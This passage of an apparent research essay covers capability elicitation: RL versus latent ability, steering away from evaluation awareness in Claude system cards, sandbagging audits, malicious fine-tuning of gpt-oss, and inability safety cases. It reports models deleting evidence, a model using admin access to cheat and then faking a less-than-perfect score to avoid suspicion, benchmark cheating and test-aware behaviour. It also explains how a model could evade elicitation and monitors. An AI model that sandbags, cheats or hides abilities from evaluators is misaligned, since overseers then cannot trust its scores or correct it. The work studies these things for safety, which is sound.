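| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
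|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had 256 attempts at each problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, another RL-trained version of the model solved 19. The original solved the same 19 and four others. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL does not give models new reasoning abilities. But a model distilled from a stronger one solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts they were given.

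RL can make a model lose rare solutions because it trains on few attempts per problem, and these seldom include one. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that updates from easier problems meanwhile concentrate the model's probability on fewer kinds of answer, and that the rare solution may disappear before training reinforces it. Zhou reduced this loss of solutions by keeping the model close to its original behavior on problems where the original model had failed all eight attempts.

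Other work also favors the view that training reveals an existing ability. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current RL mostly preserves the original model's range of solutions rather than expanding it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) attributes the improvement to changes in the final output distribution, not in how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

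### Evidence that RL adds solutions

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by tracking individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Early in training, the model began solving some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Longer training made the balance worse. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

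Chen and colleagues then changed the method to focus on problems with few or no successes. This raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three tests, the new method's pass@256 was within half a percentage point of the original model's. These results are good evidence that RL need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that RL expands that range.

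Failing a problem 256 times also does not prove that a model cannot solve it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The model may therefore have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems all along, though rarely. Chen and colleagues analyzed this sampling noise separately, but 256 failures on a single problem cannot show whether the model solves it rarely or never.

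Other evidence also suggests that RL can expand a model's abilities. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a longer RL experiment called ProRL kept increasing the range of problems a model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but leveled off on others. The survey attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suits the task. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal reasoning-related features that emerged only later in RL, although most of the features it examined already existed and only grew stronger.

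The two sides may partly be describing the same process at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes long solutions possible by improving individual steps the model can already take. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step from 70% to 95%, the model's success rate on a 40-step problem rises from less than one in a million to 13%. By Li and Liu's standard of what a model can practically produce, RL has then created the ability to solve the problem, even though it only reweighted existing steps.

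### Does a high k reward guessing?

If the right answer is one of a few possibilities, a model will eventually guess it without solving the problem. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The original model answered all of them correctly given 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 values would find the right answer to a problem within 100 attempts 97% of the time.

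One proposed measure is the share of problems a model solves with at least a given reliability. On five kinds of math problem that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 15% of problems at least one time in five, but only 1% at least four times in five. After RL with GRPO, these figures rose to 23% and 12%. These gains do not settle whether the model learned new solutions, because making a rare solution more frequent also raises reliability.

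Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, instead required both the answer and the written reasoning to be right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give the right answer at least once in that many attempts about 64% of the time. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, another test, which includes many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it made mistakes.

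Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems that the original model got right, they found at least one valid solution. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing inflates the original model's results on some math tests, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

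In these experiments, standard RL mostly increased how often models produced solutions they could already reach, though it also added some new ones, depending on the task and method. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they are a poor guide to the limits of RL in frontier models.

### Vectors that learn from labels

A steering vector trained on labeled examples can store information about the task. To test how much, Dubiński and colleagues trained one vector for each of their two tasks and added it at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, without changing Qwen's weights. The table compares the letter-counting vector with the better of the two models that learned to count letters from unrelated text, and the random-network vector with the model that learned the network from unrelated text.

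| Test | Trained vector | Model trained on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, familiar inputs (R²) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Same inputs, each increased by 0.5 (R²) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Same inputs, written as words (R²) | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 (accuracy) | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 (accuracy) | 0.0% | 11.1% |

On familiar inputs, the vector predicted the random network's outputs as well as the trained model did. When the inputs changed slightly, it did much worse than the trained model, and its R² was negative, meaning it was less accurate than always predicting the average. The vector seems to have captured a rough version of the function that worked mainly for the kind of input it was trained on.

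Still, the vector did better on familiar inputs than the best straight-line prediction. The function was random, so the original model could not have contained information about it, and the vector must have supplied that information. The weak form of the reweighting claim, that steering adds no information about the task, is therefore false for this vector. The vector also outperformed every prompt the researchers tried, including one with 128 worked examples, which did worse than always giving the average answer. Steering succeeded where prompting failed, but this is not evidence of a hidden ability, because the vector was trained on far more examples than the prompt contained.

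Letter counting is more ambiguous. Qwen already had some ability, and the best instruction raised its accuracy to only 29.8%, compared with 48.8% for the vector. The vector may have elicited counting that the prompts did not, or it may have taught a shortcut for small numbers. Its failure on counts above 10 fits a shortcut, but the original model almost never got those right either.

For an evaluator, then, how an intervention's values were chosen matters more than whether it changes activations or weights. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* classifies training a soft prompt or an internal layer as fine-tuning for a specific capability, and a vector trained on answers belongs in the same category. The reasoning vectors that other researchers trained with RL are an intermediate case, because the rewards depended on whether each attempt was right but didn't supply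 worked solutions.

### When the difference matters

Someone who has stolen a model's weights cares about the performance they can get with their data, computing power and expertise, not about whether training reveals an ability or teaches it. If 50,000 examples are easy to collect, a taught ability may be as dangerous as a latent one. But for many dangerous tasks, correct examples are hard to get, and an attacker who could write thousands of them would have less need of the model. An evaluator assessing this threat should therefore report how much data, computing power and expertise it took to reach a given level of performance, which is more informative than classifying the ability as latent or taught.

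An intervention that only makes existing solutions more frequent can still increase the danger. If each attempt requires weeks in a laboratory, an ability that succeeds 1% of the time is of little use until training makes it reliable. But if an attacker can automatically check whether a piece of code breaks into a system, a 1% success rate may already be enough, because 100 attempts will probably include one that works.

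Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it matters much more when evaluators are trying to find out if a model is concealing something. The model's earlier low score was accurate if training taught the ability. But if the model had been holding the ability back, its other scores are suspect too, including those on tasks for which nobody has good training examples.

A model can have a latent ability without concealing it. The original models in the RL experiments could produce correct solutions but rarely did, and there is no reason to think they were hiding them. In the UK auditing game, training also improved honest models. A large gain from very little data is more suspicious when comparable honest models do not show it, especially if the training examples could not have taught the skill.

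## What developers have tried on frontier models

Developers have used internal interventions on their frontier models to study both propensity and capability. They steer a model's activations to learn how it would behave if it did not recognize a test, and they change its weights through training to learn how well it can perform dangerous tasks. Both kinds of results can appear in the same system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, so they are easy to confuse.

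### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to measure this effect with 100 honeypot prompts, artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

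The researchers then collected 14 vectors that they suspected represented evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For one, they took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from each vector at every token position and counted how often it misbehaved.

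| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypot figure is the highest from 14 vectors, most of which gave between 0% and 5%. The sabotage figure comes from one or a few answers out of 50. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

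As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random autoencoder features of the same length. These reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misbehavior, so the effect of the chosen features was probably not due just to disturbing the model. The control is weaker for the four vectors made from prompts, because the researchers did not adjust those to the same length.

In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been passing its techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model can delete the files unrecorded during a maintenance window. The unsteered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing the decision. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model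 in a mode where it takes every available action without considering the ethics, or may simply have damaged its reasoning. If the damage explains the deletion, the experiment is weak evidence of how an undamaged model would behave in real use.

The vectors may also have represented more than evaluation awareness. Anthropic could not rule out that they captured a tendency to behave well too, but considered this unlikely because the prompts used to create them did not mention good or bad conduct. It seems harder to dismiss the subtler possibility that a model worse at noticing fake or suspicious content is also worse at noticing harmful requests, whether or not it recognizes a test.

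To check whether these features matter without steering, the researchers sampled ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. These four features therefore seem to play a small part in the model's normal behavior.

That earlier version was also easier to steer into misbehavior, and with some vectors it misbehaved in more of the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement during training, but that the final model also improved for other reasons. It added that the model was not necessarily deceiving anyone, since recognizing a test might just remind it of its ethical principles.

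The same pattern appeared in 50 longer scenarios, where another model played the user and the surrounding systems. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed mining equipment that was poisoning villages downstream. Without steering, it called the situation a test and refused to take part. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it continued to maximize production. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. On average, it never behaved worse than the unsteered Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

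### Amplifying the difference between two models

Anthropic also tried an intervention on the token scores, called logit diff amplification. It exaggerates whatever distinguishes a new model from an older one:

amplified scores = new scores + α · (new scores − old scores)

At α = 1 and temperature 1, each token's probability is proportional to its squared probability in the new model divided by its probability in the old one. Suppose the old model gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the new one gives it 2%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, amplification raises this to about 29%. Testers can then see a rare new behavior in a handful of samples instead of hundreds.

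Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about testing more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 did not identify the scenario as a test, but the amplified model did. Amplification also made the model blunter when it corrected users, which Anthropic attributes to training against sycophancy. The method changes the token scores differently for every prompt, unlike a fixed vector at the last layer. It still relies on differences that the two models already express in their token probabilities, so it might not reveal an ability that both models hide.

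### A model with a known difference

Nobody knows exactly how Sonnet 4.5 would act outside tests, so Anthropic could not check whether steering reproduced that behavior. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, built a model whose behavior in deployment they knew, so they could make this check. They trained it on documents that described it as using Python type hints (optional notes in a program about what kind of data a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment. The documents also said the model recognizes a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. The researchers then used expert iteration to reinforce the use of type hints in evaluation settings.

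The resulting model wrote type hints more often in evaluations than in deployment. Adding a steering vector made it act as if it were in deployment even when the evaluation cue was present. The researchers had computed the vector from the model before the extra training, so it could not contain anything the model later learned about type hints or the cue. A developer could do the same with an early version of a model, before training could make it behave differently in tests.

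The study is good evidence that this kind of steering can work, but using type hints is a habit of style, and such habits are often easy to steer. Choosing to sabotage a project depends much more on the situation. The study also concerns propensity rather than capability, because the model could already write programs with or without type hints.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic had a better way to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks that start as copies of the model under study. One, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The other reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together to make the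 reconstruction match the original more closely. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they became more informative as it went on.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers used the verbalizer just before the model's answers in simulated audits. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing, they found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of answers, and in most of these the model did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. They found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 answers from Anthropic's own use of the model for programming, although Anthropic warns that real work with higher stakes might produce more.

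The researchers then steered an early version of the model with vectors made from pairs of automatically generated prompts. The three vectors represented recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each vector at all layers, at about the greatest strength that did not make the answers degenerate. As controls, they built vectors the same way from irrelevant pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." These are a stricter comparison than a random direction because they also represent real differences in meaning.

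Suppressing the three vectors made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. The largest effect was on cooperation with users who wanted help doing harm. The effect was small for deception, on which no answer scored above 4 out of 10 even with steering. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. As with earlier models, Anthropic describes the increases as modest and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation as limited.

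The largest effect was on cooperation with misuse, which fits the suspicion that these vectors also weaken a model's wariness of users. But the experiment could also underestimate the effect of evaluation awareness. A separate detector that Anthropic built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. If vectors built in a similar way capture only part of what the verbalizer detects, suppressing them may leave much of the model's evaluation awareness intact.

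All these steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview measured the models' behavior. Neither system card reports that steering raised a dangerous-capability score.

### Testing what Mythos Preview can do

Anthropic relied on training and prompting for its capability scores. It found that refusals can lower scores on biological tests, so it also ran those tests on a "helpful-only" version, trained to remove the model's safeguards against harmful requests. This training is an intervention on the weights and a reasonable way to reduce refusals. It may do little against a model that complies but gives bad answers, as the two sandbagging models in the UK auditing game did.

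Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 597 came from the helpful-only version of the model on biological tasks, and the rest came from the final model on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it flagged. Most of those turned out not to be sandbagging. In four, for example, the model had found a way to cheat and decided against it, and in five it refused the task only after submitting a good answer.

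One transcript showed possible sandbagging. The model was asked to predict a set of data, and it used its administrator access to find the correct answers. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but it chose a version with an error of 0.89, still well within the passing limit, because it reasoned that a perfect result would look suspicious. This was not a central example of sandbagging, as Anthropic also says, because the model was hiding that it had cheated and its score overstated what it could do honestly. Anthropic still found the behavior concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier models.

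This review can catch a model that writes about holding back, or whose mistakes look deliberate, but it could easily miss one that makes plausible mistakes without comment. Anthropic separately looked for coded messages in an earlier version's written reasoning and concluded that there were probably none. It notes that the model may still not write down everything a monitor would need to know.

Other tests measured whether Mythos Preview could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed while it worked on something else. In a set of long tasks called SHADE-Arena, it succeeded 4% to 5% of the time when it could reason at length and a monitor could read that reasoning. Opus 4.6 succeeded at most 3% of the time. Prompts that reduced refusals did not improve Mythos Preview's success rate, and the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the normal one. Anthropic took this as evidence that prompting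 could not raise the rate much further. It added that eliciting any substantially greater ability would require fine-tuning, which it had not attempted.

The researchers also refined their prompts step by step, asking the model to act only when it was confident of escaping notice. On SHADE-Arena, the model then made fewer attempts, but a larger share of them succeeded. The same prompts lowered that share on a second set of tasks, so they were probably overfitted to SHADE-Arena.

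A last test shows how strongly a measured ability can depend on the prompt. The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos Preview could misbehave so rarely that a short evaluation would miss it. They told it to perform a harmless action 1% of the time and sampled it 4,000 times, so a perfect result would be about 40 occurrences.

| Help given in the prompt | Occurrences in 4,000 samples |
|---|---|
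| None | 0 |
| A nudge to think of a strategy first | 0 |
| A random identifier | 2 |
| Instructions for generating randomness | 18 |

Without help, the model usually reasoned that 1% is unlikely and decided against the action every time. A tester who tried only the plain prompt would have recorded no ability, but a simple instruction got the model almost halfway to the target. The instruction supplied the method, so it partly taught the model how to do the task. The model had not found the method on its own, even with a nudge, which is somewhat reassuring as long as nobody gives it a method.

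Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably could not perform complicated covert tasks reliably. It called the evidence moderately strong but listed three weaknesses. The tests did not closely match the tasks that matter, and the secret-keeping tests may have been unrealistically hard because they put the secret in the prompt. The model also had not been fine-tuned on the tasks, so it might have been sandbagging.

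### Later Claude models

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sandbagging when monitoring Mythos 5.1. But it also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more likely to lie when instructed to in a system prompt. The absence of sandbagging in monitored work is therefore somewhat less reassuring, since a model that lies when instructed to might also underperform when instructed to.

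Mythos 5.2 followed in November, together with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Evaluation awareness had become more common. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, relates that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for it, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. For a score that high, the model's activations had to connect its recognition of a test to something it chose to do. (The 7.6% for Mythos Preview counted individual answers and used a looser definition, so the two figures are not comparable.)

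A connection to some choice could mean anything from a passing remark to a refusal that would not happen in real use. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. The criticism seems fair, because the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview were meant to estimate this effect, and it matters more for a model that recognizes tests more often.

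A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models often cheated and ran it with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

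The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line was also far more obvious than the clues in most tests. But if the result holds up, a good score on a recognizable test is much weaker evidence about ordinary conduct for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor.

The intervention was only a prompt, so anyone with ordinary access can repeat it. Developers can add a line to say that the model is being tested, but adding one to say that the situation is real may itself look like part of a test. Intervening on the activations could therefore work better than prompting for suppressing evaluation awareness, provided the vectors suppress that awareness and not something else.

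The evidence on Mythos 5.2's biology capabilities included trials in which teams of people used the model to work on demanding scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of these trials. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

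Such trials measure what skilled people can get out of a model in a limited time, which is close to the threat that matters for misuse. They don't test what the same people could do with a model trained or steered to avoid its typical mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the next threshold for biological risk. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around these mistakes, and he doubts that such trials will give advance warning.

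### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do with them, so its tests have to account for people who will retrain the model. OpenAI tried to do this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in two fields, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

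For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. They were directly trying to raise dangerous-capability scores, unlike in the steering experiments on Claude.

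The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This design avoids having to distinguish elicitation from teaching, and it lets the developer act as a capable attacker would, which prompting cannot do. But the conclusion depends partly on a comparison with other open models. Showing that a model adds little to what they already provide supports a claim about the effect of releasing it, but doesn't show that the model is harmless.

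The estimate also depends on how well the training works. Reinforcement learning can fail to bring out an ability, as it did with some of the models built to hide one. OpenAI had no password it could use to check how much of gpt-oss's ability its training had brought out. A low score could mean that the model had little more ability to bring out, or that the researchers chose the wrong tasks, rewards or tools. Later attackers may have better methods, and they can apply them to the same weights for years.

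The null results for Claude are ambiguous in the same way. Suppressing evaluation awareness left Sonnet 4.5's rate of financial crime at zero. The model may have been unwilling to commit such crimes in any setting, or the vectors may have missed whatever it used to recognize those scenarios as tests. The earlier version did respond to the same vectors, which is some evidence that the method can work on such a model. Anthropic has less evidence about Mythos Preview's covert abilities, because it did not try the fine-tuning that might have raised the score.

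## What a failed elicitation says about a missing capability

Developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes these inability arguments as the core of safety cases so far, a safety case being a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The usual evidence is a failed elicitation, in which testers tried to get a model to do something dangerous and did not succeed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument in six steps. Slightly condensed, it depends on four premises:

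- A model that could cause the harm could also do the test tasks.
- If the model could do the test tasks, the elicitation method would have brought this out.
- The model did not adapt its behavior to defeat the method.
- Nobody will find a much better method while the model is in use.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that solves 30% of a set of problems under one prompt can solve at least 30% of them. Another prompt, vector or training run may raise the score, and a lower score from a new method does not cancel the earlier success. Therefore:

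true ability ≥ best score under any method tried

This assumes that the score is valid. Lucky guesses and memorized solutions inflate it, and so does training that teaches the task. An upper bound needs another term:

true ability ≤ best score + the most that any untried method could add

Testing measures the best score, but the margin added to that score for untried methods has to come from an argument about those methods. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance, but that bound is only as good as this argument. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that doesn't say how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration. The paper cites evidence that, on some tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation affected performance much more than changing the model version.

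*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavior cannot show that a model fails to draw a distinction unless the model cooperates, though it can show that a model does draw one. More effort at elicitation does not by itself remove this limit. Suppose a weak model cannot tell two kinds of problem apart, so it has to give both the same answer. A stronger model that can tell them apart can also give both that answer, which makes its behavior identical to the weak model's. The weak model cannot imitate a stronger model that answers the two kinds differently.

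The proof assumes that the stronger model can plan and carry out a perfect imitation, which may be too hard for a real model. It also treats a fine-tuned model as a new agent, so it does not rule out ending the imitation through training. An evaluator can therefore use training to depend less on the model's cooperation.

### Whether the task stands for the danger

A failed test is reassuring only if the harm requires the capability the test measures. A model that cannot write a program to break into a network might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that testers may be able to justify their choice of tasks for misuse, provided they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the choice for a model acting on its own, because it might use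 a route that no person would think of.

The best reply is to test steps that every known route to the real attack requires and that are easier than the attack itself. If a model cannot do one of them, it probably cannot complete the attack by any known route. But this doesn't rule out unknown routes, and because the steps are easier than the attack, the tests raise more false alarms. Developers do not always have tasks this well matched to the danger. Anthropic acknowledged this about its tests of covert ability in Mythos Preview.

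### Whether the method would have found the ability

Experiments on models built to hide a capability give good reason to doubt any single elicitation method, because grafting recovered almost all of the capability from some models and none from others. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the elicitation, and Redwood Research distinguishes two.

Human-bounding elicitation estimates what a person could get out of the model, so the testers do not have to find the model's true limit. The evaluator compares the testers with the likely attackers. If 100 skilled contractors work full time and fail, a lone terrorist with the same access and less skill will probably fail too.

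Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something in deployment brings out behavior that the test did not. There is no human attacker to compare with, so the testers need to get close to the model's real limit. A claim to have done that is much harder to justify than a claim to have matched an attacker.

One common method is to prompt a helpful-only model, as Anthropic did in its biology tests of Mythos Preview. Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training probably removes any underperformance that also occurs during the training. For example, it would probably remove underperformance caused by aversion to harm if the training includes some dangerous requests. But a model that sandbags only on the most important tests might never do so during helpful-only training, in which case the training would leave the sandbagging in place.

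The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training problems and training removes that underperformance. Suppose a developer trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other models, and collusion is not among those five, training may not remove the sandbagging. Something similar happened with Oak in the UK auditing game, where training on tasks it did not sandbag did not restore its hacking score.

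The training examples may also be too poor. Redwood Research points out that AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants did. Teaching an agent to imitate those people could lower its performance.

Evaluators can address these doubts by testing the method on models known to hide abilities. If it works on several that hide them in different ways, it is more likely to work on an unfamiliar model. There is also a theoretical reason for optimism, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model should be able to learn from few examples. But success rates on the test models probably overstate somewhat how well the method works on unfamiliar ones, and researchers can check recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen.

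### Whether the model adapted

A capable model might recognize the elicitation and respond to it. Jang and colleagues showed that a model can resist reinforcement learning. Redwood Research discusses Fabien Roger's argument that supervised fine-tuning has a weakness too. Models can often recognize text they wrote themselves, so a model could predict the demonstrations as well as possible during training, then sandbag once it notices that it is writing the answer.

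As a possible countermeasure, developers could insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own text, so the model cannot predict which kind comes next. They could also check whether the model predicts good answers much better than it produces them. In reinforcement learning, a person could tell the model to try a particular strategy and verify that it does, which makes it harder for the model to avoid every strategy that works. Redwood Research considers this area promising but underexplored.

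Selective sandbagging is also risky for the model. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, those scores may look odd next to the others, and if it underperforms on many, ordinary training puts pressure on it to stop. But evaluators can recognize odd scores only if they know what to expect, and in the UK auditing game they mistook the ordinary weaknesses of honest models for sandbagging.

Redwood Research also thought that the models of the time could barely reason about sandbagging. That argument is weaker now, because Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a less accurate answer to avoid looking suspicious. Models also behave differently when they think they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports the effect of editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being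 evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results concern the propensity to act covertly, so they are only indirect evidence that a model would hide an ability.

Steering gives the model fewer chances to adapt than training does, because the researcher chooses the change and the model learns nothing from it. But earlier training may already have made the model resistant to steering. For example, models trained with circuit breakers withstood many fixed edits, and they didn't need to detect the edits to do so.

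### Whether a later method will do better

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would have. A developer who tests a model at release cannot try techniques that others will invent a year later.

If the weights are secure, the developer can repeat the tests as techniques improve and restrict the model when a result is worrying. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer cannot restrict them later. Redwood Research doubts that any group of testers can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack's settings to each model. Most current defenses failed. An attack's failure at its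 default settings is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

METR (2024), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, turns the premise into a prediction that others can check. Under its guidelines, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin covers later improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and if it succeeds easily, the declaration was wrong.

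### Does tampering give a safer estimate?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose testing language models by changing their activations or weights, even if users will only be able to send text. This is similar to how engineers test buildings under greater loads than they expect the buildings to carry.

Researchers tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They used five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP for the original model and three of the unlearning methods.

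| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a separate attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

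Changing the activations gave a less useful bound than fine-tuning, which consistently matched or exceeded the best input attack. But the success of activation changes correlated with that of input attacks, so it helped predict which models were vulnerable.

Someone with the weights can also use any prompt, so the best possible attack with the weights must be at least as strong as the best possible prompt. But the attacks that testers find with the weights may be weaker than the prompts they find. On the original Llama, an input attack reached 75% while tampering reached 71%. In Bas and Novak's experiments, prompts also elicited public figures much better than steering did. An evaluator should therefore use the best score from all the methods. That score is usually higher than one from prompts alone, but it is still a lower bound on what the model can do.

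The evidence also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and its descendants. These models had suppressed knowledge, so fine-tuning only had to undo a recent change. Tampering may be less reliable for detecting an ability that requires long sequences of correct actions.

### An illustrative calculation

How much should a failed elicitation reduce the estimated chance of a hidden ability? Let P be the chance before the test and m the share of hidden abilities that the method misses. If a model without the ability never passes, the remaining chance after a failure is

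P·m / (P·m + 1 − P)

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. They start from a 20% chance of a hidden ability.

| Tests that the model failed | Share of hidden abilities missed | Remaining chance |
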